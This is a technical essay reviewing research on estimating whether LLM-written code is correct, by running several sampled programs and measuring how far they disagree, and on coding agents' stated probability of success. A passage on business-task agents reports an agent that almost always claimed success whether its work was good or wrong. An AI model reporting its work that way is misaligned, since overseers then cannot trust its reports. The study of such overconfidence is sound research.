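Running a single program shows little about whether it is correct, because nobody has written down the right outputs for a new task. But if the model writes the program ten times, all ten versions can be run on the same inputs. If two versions return different results for the same input, at least one is wrong. The amount of disagreement serves as an uncertainty score, and computing it requires no reference solution or token probabilities.

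### Why text is a poor guide

The method derives from semantic entropy, the entropy of samples grouped by meaning, which Kuhn and colleagues devised for question answering. On a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy predicted whether answers from OPT-30B, an open model from 2022, were correct with an AUROC of 0.83. Ten samples formed 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

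With programs, similar text is weak evidence of similar results. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) describe a task that requires counting the passengers over 60 in a list of records, each of which holds the passenger's age in its 12th and 13th characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct wrote three correct programs that loop over the records in different ways. CodeGen-6B, an older open model, wrote three programs that look almost identical and differ only in which characters they read as the age. All three are wrong, and no two do the same thing. When Sharma and David applied the original method for prose to GPT-3.5's programs on easy problems, its correlation with correctness was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

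*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of grouping programs. Grouping them by their outputs when run gave the strongest correlation with correctness on each of the four models tested. Grouping by whether one text implies another, or by the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content), did much worse. CodeBLEU, a similarity measure that accounts for syntax and control flow, can detect some differences between algorithms but misses small edits that change the result without changing the control flow.

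### The procedure

1. Sample K programs from the model for the same task, at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Generate N inputs by fuzzing, a testing technique that makes random changes to a few valid inputs.
3. Run every program on every input, with a time limit, and record the output or the type of error.
4. Put programs whose N results are all identical into one behavioural cluster. The share of the K programs in cluster i is pᵢ.
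5. Compute an uncertainty score from the sizes of the clusters and, in some methods, the distances between them.

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuzzer that starts from a benchmark's example inputs and changes their values but not their types. It adds 1, 10 or a random amount to a number, inserts or deletes characters in a string, and swaps, duplicates or removes elements of a list. For tasks without examples, a language model can write some, or software can derive inputs from the types in the function's signature.

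Fuzzing produces inputs without expected outputs, which is enough for comparing sampled versions. The model could instead write complete tests, but it may get the expected outputs wrong. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that when a program written by GPT-3.5 or the small model StableCode failed a test written by the same model, the test was often wrong.

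### Equivalence on all inputs

Two programs in the same cluster agree on N inputs but may differ on another. No algorithm can determine whether two programs are equivalent for every pair. Such an algorithm could also decide whether any given program P finishes, which Turing proved impossible. It would only have to check whether a program that runs P and then returns 0 is equivalent to one that just returns 0. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it is correct on all inputs.

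Sharma and David use bounded symbolic execution instead. This technique runs a program on symbols that stand for any value. At a line such as `if age > 60`, it follows both branches, records the condition for each, and expresses the results as formulas in the inputs. Two programs are equivalent, as far as the search has gone, if their formulas agree under every condition. One comparison can cover infinitely many inputs, whereas a fuzzer tries ten or a thousand.

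Sharma and David search for up to ten seconds per pair for an input that separates the two programs, and count them as equivalent if they find none. This is dangerous because programs that differ but are hard to analyze can be counted as equivalent, which makes the model look too confident. Wei and colleagues allowed 30 seconds, but their tool still often ran out of time on complex programs. It also explored impossible inputs, such as arrays of negative length. In their comparison, symbolic clustering performed much worse than running the code.

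Sharma and David sampled five programs for each problem they used from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. They call the correlation between uncertainty and correctness strong in their abstract and weak in their list of contributions. On the easy problems, the correlation was −0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and −0.24 for CodeGen-6B. By a convention that Valentin and colleagues use, the first is moderate and the second is weak. Treating all five samples as equally likely, instead of using their token probabilities, gave similar values of −0.51 and −0.31.

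Their formula adds up −log p over the clusters without weighting each term by p, so it isn't an entropy. For clusters with probabilities 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001, they get 7.4, whereas the entropy is about 0.005 nats. They also report that an abstention rule accepted wrong programs in 0.01% of cases, but with at most 831 problems, a single such case would be 0.12%. Accuracy, false positives and false negatives should add up to 100%, which would make the true figure nearer 1% or 2%.

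### Counting clusters and measuring distance

Suppose ten programs fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. Their entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

This figure depends only on the sizes of the clusters. Two programs that differ on a single input raise it as much as two that never agree. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, therefore add a distance dᵢⱼ between clusters, which is the average difference between their results over the N inputs. Two equal outputs count as 0 and two different outputs as 1. If only one program crashes, that also counts as 1. If both crash, the difference is 0.8 for different errors and 0.6 for the same error. Two scores follow:

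SDE = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, over all pairs of clusters i < j

DSDE = Σ pᵢ d꜀ᵢ, over all clusters i other than c

Semantic distance entropy (SDE) measures how much the sampled programs differ from one another, while dominant semantic distance entropy (DSDE) measures how much they differ from the program the system would deliver, which belongs to cluster c. He et al. use the first sample as the delivered program.

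In the example, let the delivered program belong to the cluster of six. Suppose that the clusters of six and three differ on a tenth of the inputs, while the single program differs from both on all of them. Then

SDE = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.108

DSDE = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.13

| | Entropy | SDE | DSDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two larger clusters differ on a tenth of inputs | 0.90 | 0.108 | 0.13 |
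| All clusters differ on all inputs | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

DSDE also depends on which program comes first. If the system were about to deliver the odd one out, DSDE would be 0.90 in both rows.

Two LiveCodeBench tasks show how DSDE can differ when entropy is the same. For each task, GPT-4o mini or a similar model wrote ten programs, which fell into one cluster of eight and one of two, with an entropy of 0.50. The first task is to replace every digit of each number with that number's largest digit and add up the results. The clusters differed on a tenth of the inputs, DSDE was 0.02, and the delivered program was correct. The second task is to simulate pouring water between a glass and a mug. The clusters differed on every input, the delivered program came from the smaller cluster, and DSDE was 0.80. All ten programs were wrong.

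The digit task also shows how fuzzing can mislead. The two dissenting programs crash on negative numbers, while the other eight turn −12 into 222 because they count the minus sign as a digit. If the task covers only positive numbers, as its examples suggest, all ten programs are right and the disagreement comes from unsuitable inputs.

Grouping programs by exact match also gives a noisy measurement. If two programs agree on 90% of all inputs and are tested on ten random ones, the measured share of agreement will average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The chance that all ten outputs match is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) compare such estimates by their signal-to-noise ratio, the squared mean divided by the variance. In this example, the ratio is 90 for the graded measure (the share of agreement)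 and 0.54 for exact match. They prove that with m tests, the ratio is always at least m² times higher for the graded measure. But a less noisy measurement does not necessarily predict correctness better. In their experiments, exact match had a slightly higher rank correlation with correctness, while graded similarity was generally better for choosing which program to deliver.

Chen and colleagues had already used graded similarity to choose which program to deliver. Their system picks the program whose outputs most often match those of the other samples, which amounts to picking the one with the lowest DSDE. With GPT-3.5 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, 85.4% of the chosen programs were correct. Choosing by clusters gave 75.0%, less than the 78.7% without any selection.

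### What disagreement proves

Let I be the probability that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on a random input, and E the probability that one sampled program gives a wrong output on a random input. Valentin and colleagues call I the incoherence and prove that

I ≤ 2E

If two sampled programs give different outputs on a sampled input, they can't both match the right output, so at least one is wrong. The probability of disagreement is therefore at most the sum of the two programs' probabilities of being wrong. Both programs come from the same model and prompt, so each of these probabilities is E, and the sum is 2E.

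Equivalently, the error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If we draw two of the ten programs at random, with replacement, and count their outputs as either equal or different, the probability of a difference is exactly twice the SDE, so the bound becomes E ≥ SDE. In the example, the ten programs must be wrong on at least 10.8% of the tested inputs on average, whatever the right outputs are, or on at least 27% if the clusters all give different outputs on every tested input.

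The bound holds only if every input is valid for the task and has a single correct output. It also applies to the average over the sampled programs, not to the one program the system delivers. Valentin and colleagues describe their method as free of false positives, meaning that any disagreement proves the model sometimes errs on the task. The delivered program may still be correct, so a system that abstained at the first disagreement would reject many correct programs.

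Sampled programs can agree and still be wrong. A disagreement rate I of 0 is compatible with an error rate E of 0, when all the programs are right, and with an E of 1, when they all give the same wrong output on every input. More sampling can only confirm that I is small. For example, if 59 independent trials, each with two fresh programs and a fresh input, produce no disagreement, then I is below 5% with 95% confidence, but E could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

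Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models released up to mid-2025, using ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. Among tasks on which a model made any error, its programs disagreed in an average of 66% of cases on HumanEval and 69% on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but the rates varied widely.

| Model | Errors revealed, MBPP | Errors revealed, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 92% |
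| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 28% |

The two Claude models had the lowest error rates on HumanEval, and most of their errors were shared by all ten samples. Opus 4's mean error was 6.3% over all HumanEval tasks and 6.0% over those where its programs agreed completely, so complete agreement barely lowered the expected error.

Sampling more programs reveals more errors, but the gains shrink. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs revealed 40% of the errors, ten revealed 72%, and fifty revealed 81% at five times the cost of ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the share of errors revealed from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. Using ten times as many inputs added only three percentage points.

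### How well the scores rank programs

He and colleagues tested SDE and DSDE on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, using ten programs and ten inputs per problem. The table gives the AUROC for telling right programs from wrong ones. HonestCoder, an earlier method, compares embeddings, data flow and syntax. For the semantic-entropy column, a language model judges which programs are equivalent.

| Model | Right at first try | DSDE | SDE | Incoherence | HonestCoder | Semantic entropy |
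|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 61% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

DSDE lies between 0.81 and 0.84 for all four models, well above the older methods. Claude Opus 4.5, which stronger models have since followed, writes much better code than the other three, yet DSDE ranks its programs about as well as theirs. The rows for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini are somewhat suspect because several of their figures match to three decimals, including all those for HonestCoder, even though one model solves far more problems than the other.

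The distances probably contribute less to the improvement than He and colleagues suggest. Incoherence, as Valentin and colleagues define it, measures the share of inputs on which programs differ. Apart from crashes, it is twice the SDE, so the two should rank programs almost identically. The gap of up to 0.29 suggests that the baseline was run in some other form, and He and colleagues classify it as a yes-or-no comparison with the dominant cluster. In a check of time limits with GPT-4o mini, they also list an undefined score labeled SE, which reaches 0.824, against 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE. If SE is the plain entropy of the same clusters, then most of the improvement comes from running the programs, and comparing them with the delivered program adds about 0.02.

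The method took about 5.7 seconds per task, including three seconds for sampling. With only three programs and three inputs, it took two seconds and still gave an AUROC of 0.78. Using more than ten of either brought no measurable gain. Without example inputs from the benchmark, DSDE's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.79. It reached 0.75 on MBPP, and between 0.75 and 0.80 on versions of HumanEval in Python, Java and C++.

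On BigCodeBench the AUROC dropped to 0.67. These tasks involve side effects, random operations and often several acceptable outputs, so two correct programs may return different results. He et al. therefore had to change the grouping for this benchmark, putting programs together if they satisfied the same conditions of the specification. They describe the tasks as repository-scale, but according to Menet et al. the benchmark has the format of HumanEval with calls to 139 external libraries. Even the lower AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform for an agent that edits a large codebase.

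On the easy third of LiveCodeBench, DSDE scored 0.48 for Claude Opus 4.5, no better than chance. He et al. attribute this to the small number of failures, since the model solved 95% of these problems, leaving perhaps 16 wrong programs to rank. Another reason may be that when a strong model fails an easy task, it tends to fail the same way every time, as the Claude 4 results on HumanEval suggest.

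### Agreement on the same wrong program

Wei and colleagues measured this failure on the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, sampling six programs for each. Among problems where at least three of the six programs were wrong, five or all six formed a single wrong cluster in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B. A score based on disagreement indicates near certainty in these cases, so no threshold can separate them from problems that the model has solved.

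One of their examples asks how many steps it takes to collect the numbers from 1 to k while going backwards through a list. Qwen3-8B wrote three programs that traverse the list in different ways but miscount the steps identically, so their entropy is zero. More samples from the same model would probably repeat the mistake, because it comes from how the model interprets the task. GLM4-9B also got the problem wrong, but in a different way, so pooling the two models' programs revealed the disagreement.

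When each model wrote three of the six programs, the share of failed problems with a dominant wrong cluster fell to 6%. Part of the drop follows from the even split, because a cluster of five then requires both models to make the same mistake. The 6% is therefore best read as how often two models of different origin share an error, which these two small models seldom do.

Ensemble semantic entropy turns this into a score. For L models, let pₗ(s) be the share of model l's programs that fall into cluster s. Average the shares over the models and take the entropy of the result:

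p̄(s) = (1/L) Σₗ pₗ(s)

H = −Σₛ p̄(s) ln p̄(s)

This version needs only samples. Another weights the programs by their token probabilities and does about equally well. The entropy splits into two parts:

H = average entropy within each model + disagreement between the models

The disagreement term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all models spread their programs over the clusters in the same proportions. This again separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, here based on what the programs do. Two models that are each unanimous for a different cluster now produce a high score, but if both are unanimous for the same wrong cluster, H is still zero.

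To test how well the score works for abstention, Wei and colleagues drew 12 programs per problem, either all from one model or six from each of two models. The system picked a program from the largest cluster and accepted it if the entropy was below a threshold. The table shows how many of the correct programs it accepted at the threshold where it also accepted 5% of the incorrect ones.

| Model | Second model | Right programs accepted, one model | Right programs accepted, two models |
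|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | 40% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | 18% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 41% | 60% |

The 53.4% improvement in accuracy given in the abstract is a relative gain for Qwen3-Coder-30B, whose share of correct accept-or-reject decisions rose from 0.41 to 0.63. The reported rates imply that about 70% of this model's selected programs were right, so accepting all of them would have raised that share to about 0.70.

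Coverage and selective risk give a fairer comparison. At the 5% limit, the single-model score would accept about 14 programs in 100, and 11% of those accepted would be wrong. With two models, the system would accept 36 in 100, and 4% of those would be wrong. However, the two-model system needs samples from both models for every task, and it may give a correct program a low score because the other model failed.

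A second model helps more when its errors differ more from the first model's. Adding gpt-oss-20B to a Qwen model strengthened the correlation between uncertainty and correctness from −0.60 to −0.71, while adding Qwen3-14B to a smaller model from the same family strengthened it only from −0.69 to −0.70. Pairing gpt-oss-120B with another model from its own family brought no gain. Pairing the two strongest models from different families, Qwen3-Coder-485B and gpt-oss-120B, strengthened the correlation by 0.03 over the Qwen model alone. If the best models come to share more of their errors because they learn from similar data, pooling them will help less.

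### Why sampling pays more for programs than for tool calls

Ye and colleagues found that drawing ten extra samples for a single tool call gave no improvement over the summed token likelihood. For programs, likelihood is a poor predictor of correctness. Sharma and David found correlations between 0.02 and 0.17, only one of them statistically significant. Wei and colleagues found that higher per-token entropy of the samples went with better programs for three of seven models, whereas the entropy of the behavioural clusters correlated negatively with program quality for all seven, between −0.60 and −0.74.

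Length explains much of this. Even if every token has a probability of 0.97, a program of 200 tokens, the typical length in Sharma and David's study, has a probability of only 0.002. Almost every sample is then a different text, and most of the variation lies in variable names, the order of statements and the choice of loop. The likelihood combines these harmless choices with the ones that affect whether the program is correct. Simple rules can find the tokens that carry the choices in a tool call, but there are no such rules for a program, where a harmless-looking `<` may be the bug.

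Programs that differ only in wording return the same outputs, so executing the samples removes this harmless variation and leaves only differences in what the programs compute. A long program has many places where such differences can arise. A model that is uncertain how to handle an empty list or a tie, for example, will often handle it differently from one sample to the next, and running the samples on a suitable input exposes the difference. A tool call such as a money transfer has few such places, and an agent can't execute it ten times to compare the results.

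## Asking the agent for its probability of success

Repeating a whole run ten times to compare the results takes a lot of compute, and may be impossible if the run changes a live system. Asking the model for its verbalized confidence, here the probability that the task will succeed, takes much less. However, these probabilities have mostly been far too high, and have only weakly separated runs that succeed from runs that fail.

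### Before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the quantity as the probability that an agent built on model M will succeed at task t, given the information I available at the time:

P( agent built on M succeeds at t | I )

In the experiments, a second agent, built on the same model as the working agent, estimates the probability of success. It can read files and search the repository, but it can't see test results. The other information it gets depends on when it makes the estimate.

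| When | What the estimator sees |
|---|---|
| Before the work | The task description and the untouched repository |
| During the work | The agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run |
| After the work | The task description, the finished patch (the changes to the code) and the repository with the patch applied |

Before the work starts, the estimator can't run code either. If it could, it might attempt the task and base its estimate on a half-finished solution.

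Other researchers have the working agent judge itself. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent writes a number from 0 to 100 with every action, and a missing number counts as 50. The number should estimate the chance that the whole run will succeed, not whether the latest step is correct, because a long task often has several valid next steps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ask the agent for a number from 0 to 100 after it has finished, with the full conversation still in its input. They first give it a list of points to consider, such as whether it ran into errors and whether the task was ambiguous.

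Asking for an estimate before the attempt is difficult with reasoning models because they produce long hidden reasoning before they answer. On a short task, a model can solve the problem in that reasoning and base its estimate on the result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched reasoning off when they asked models about single Python functions.

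### One hundred repository tasks

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software repositories. The average task involves changing 107 lines in about four files, and a run takes up to roughly 15 minutes. The models were GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all of which now have stronger successors. The "bug-finding" rows show results with a different prompt for the review after the work. That prompt is described below.

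| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Mean estimate, bug-finding | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
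| ECE, after | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, bug-finding | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Every model's average estimate after the work was more than twice its true success rate. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3.

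The estimates made after the work had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Using the model's true success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored much better, at 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence consistently exceeded the success rate under all three prompting methods it compared. It concludes that such numbers are useful for ranking but need refitting before being used as probabilities. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the ranking was poor as well.

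For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewer had more information. The 95% intervals are wide. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) before the work and 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) after it. Claude's was 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) before and 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) after. None of these differences is significant, and because all three models worked on the same 100 tasks, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with separate samples.

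Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch distracts from how hard the task is. One of their tasks was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimator put the chance of success at 45% and listed the main risk as needing the exact name of a Chromium setting without a reference. After reading the patch, the reviewer judged the logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

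Barkan and colleagues' larger experiment suggests that this isn't a general rule. They used 499 repository tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark. For four of their ten models, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call. These models judged their own runs with all the command output still in view, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer started from the finished patch. The output of failed commands may be more informative than the patch, but neither study tested this.

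### Confidence while the agent works

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, confidence tended to fall during a run whether the run was going well or badly, so a drop in confidence alone would be a poor reason to stop a run early.

| Mean estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 25% of the run | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| At 50% | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| At 75% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

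Confidence dropped in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's drop was slightly larger in successful runs (0.46) than in failed ones (0.38), so a rule that stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped successful runs slightly more often than failed ones. Gemini's AUROC improved from 0.49 to 0.64, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only 22 successes.

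At 75% of the run, Claude's average estimate was ten points below its true success rate. When the reviewer saw the finished patch instead, the average was back up to 61%. The estimates probably depend heavily on whether the work looks finished, since such a jump is hard to explain by anything the agent did in the last quarter of its runs.

Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in some models. Their agents could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate after each one. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they would evaluate the accuracy of these estimates, not the agents' success. Still, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first, because they quickly became confident on tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would fail.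 Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) reports a third pattern for eight models that control embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space. The models' forecasts started at near-complete success and gradually fell towards the actual result. Judgments made after the work were more accurate than forecasts for all eight models, but still overconfident, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.35. Confidence fell for no good reason in one experiment, rose for no good reason in another and moved the right way in a third, so a developer who wants to use it as an alarm has to test it on their own agent and prompt.

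### A prompt to find bugs

With an ordinary review prompt, the reviewer judges whether the patch is correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the reviewer's job is to find problems. The reviewer first explores the code around the patch, then searches for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, reports its findings, and only then gives a probability.

The difference is clearest on a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which search results had to include a new identifier. The patch added one line to put the identifier on the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched the way the code handles other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that the function that assembles the output would leave the field out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch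 failed.

With this prompt, the ECE of estimates made after the work fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Among failed patches, the share with an estimate of 0.7 or more fell from 72% to 45%. A review took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52 on average, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for the ordinary prompt. But for one failed fix to a login service, the bug-finding reviewer found only minor concerns and estimated an 85% chance of success, slightly below the ordinary reviewer's 92%.

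Telling an agent to check its own work seems to be less effective. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, had agents built on Qwen3.5 models solve four scientific tasks by writing code. The instructions about checking ranged from none to a ban on submitting an answer without convincing evidence. These instructions had little effect on how the agents checked their answers, but a dedicated verification tool substantially changed how they did so. Giving the agents more information about the task improved their calibration.

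### Shift and signal

A prompt can lower ECE in two ways. It may lower every estimate, which brings them closer to an overconfident model's success rate but leaves their ranking unchanged. Or it may lower the estimates for bad patches more than for good ones, which adds information. Kaddour and colleagues distinguished these effects by measuring how much each estimate fell from the ordinary review to the bug-finding review.

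| Average fall in the estimate | Successful patches | Failed patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt only shifted the estimates, and AUROC did not improve (0.58 before, 0.55 after). Refitting the ordinary estimates to the observed outcomes, which needs no second review, gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the 0.30 from the bug-finding prompt. That 0.01 is probably too optimistic. In a sample of 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves a 35% success rate by almost five points, so the researchers may have fitted and tested on the same tasks. On new tasks, the refit would have a higher ECE, but probably still well below 0.30.

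For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. The prompt may have added information for these two models, although neither increase is significant. A developer who has some past runs with known outcomes can therefore try refitting first, and use the bug-finding review only if it also improves the ranking.

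Combining the estimates from before and after the work also affects calibration and ranking differently. Taking the lower of the two reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 and left its AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher gave GPT its best AUROC of any method, 0.68, but also its worst ECE, 0.44. Taking the higher estimate is more promising for abstention, because refitting can reduce the ECE but can't improve the ranking.

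If a model's probability estimates are all too high or too low by the same amount, a developer can correct for this by moving the threshold, but the error matters when the model makes the decision. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts in sequence, each for one short Python task. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The tasks were randomly mixed, and the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Before each new offer, the model saw the results of its earlier attempts.

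Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its AUROC had not improved. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Both models' estimates stayed well above 50%, but Sonnet became much more cautious about acting on them. For all the models, a cutoff on the stated probability predicted nearly every decision to accept or decline. This is good evidence that the models' decisions depend on their stated probabilities, so inflated estimates lead directly to bad decisions.

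### Own patches and other models' patches

Since the reviewer and the worker are the same model, the high estimates might come from self-preference, a known tendency of language models to favor their own text. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini review each other's patches as well as their own.

| Mean estimate | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
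| GPT as reviewer | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Gemini as reviewer | 0.91 | 0.72 |

They conclude that GPT favors its own patches by 23 points and that Gemini favors GPT's over its own. But both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT's patches succeeded more often over the full 100 tasks (35% against 22%). A difference in patch quality therefore explains the ratings at least as well as a preference does. Both reviewers also overrated the other model's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence, and using a reviewer from another company doesn't fix inflated estimates. GPT's ranking of Gemini's patches was also worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.39.

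### Web search and code execution

In the small model that Xuan and colleagues studied, confidence in wrong answers rose with web search and fell with a code interpreter. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.86 without tools to 0.91 with search and 0.97 after the model was trained to use search. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with a code interpreter and 0.89 after training. These averages cover only questions that the model got wrong in all three settings, so a changing mix of questions can't explain the trend. The same pattern held on their other test sets.

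The explanation that running code gives clearer feedback than retrieved text is plausible. Errors and exceptions are plain signs of trouble, whereas a search almost always returns something, relevant or not. But part of the drop in confidence may have a simpler cause, code that didn't work, since prompting the untrained model to use code lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%. Confidence in wrong answers was also still extremely high, at 0.89.

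Feedback from running code also misses some kinds of mistakes. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that carried out business tasks by writing code for a company's management software. The software raised errors for bad imports and wrong field names, but not for poor choices or violations of company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. Running without errors shows only that the code is executable, but coding agents may learn in training to treat it as success.

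As a remedy, Xuan and colleagues trained the agents further with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers. On Natural Questions, this lowered the 3-billion-parameter search agent's ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70, with no loss of accuracy. On a set of factual questions outside the training data, ECE fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The code-using agent's ECE fell proportionally less on hard problems, from 0.69 to 0.57 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 0.15 to 0.06 on MATH-500. All the models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

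### What rising success rates do to overconfidence

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and GAIA, whose questions require browsing, using files and reasoning over several steps. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

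Better calibration can come entirely from better work. Suppose that a model gives every task a confidence of 0.85, whatever the task.

| Success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 85% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 97% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.5 |

As the agent's success rate rises, its overconfidence shrinks and then gives way to underconfidence. The Brier score improves throughout, even though the agent's stated probability never helps predict which tasks will fail.

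In preliminary experiments reported in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average and overestimated their scores by about 20 points, often giving an estimate near 80% regardless of how the run had gone. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5 passed 96.8% and usually underestimated its score, typically by more than ten points. For example, it estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The comparison is rough because the wording and timing of the question differed between the two experiments.

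GPT-5.6 Sol fits this pattern less well. It passed 82% of the tests but still overrated itself, giving estimates in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50%. A high average can also hide severe overconfidence on the few hard tasks. When Sol and Opus 5 tried to rebuild the PHP interpreter, both estimated their scores at around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

Some of the improvement may be real. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on short Python tasks, overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, and their AUROC seemed to rise as well. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. But some of the earlier overconfidence came from benchmark errors, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because previous work had found errors in the other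 24. Calibration improved for almost every agent on the corrected set.

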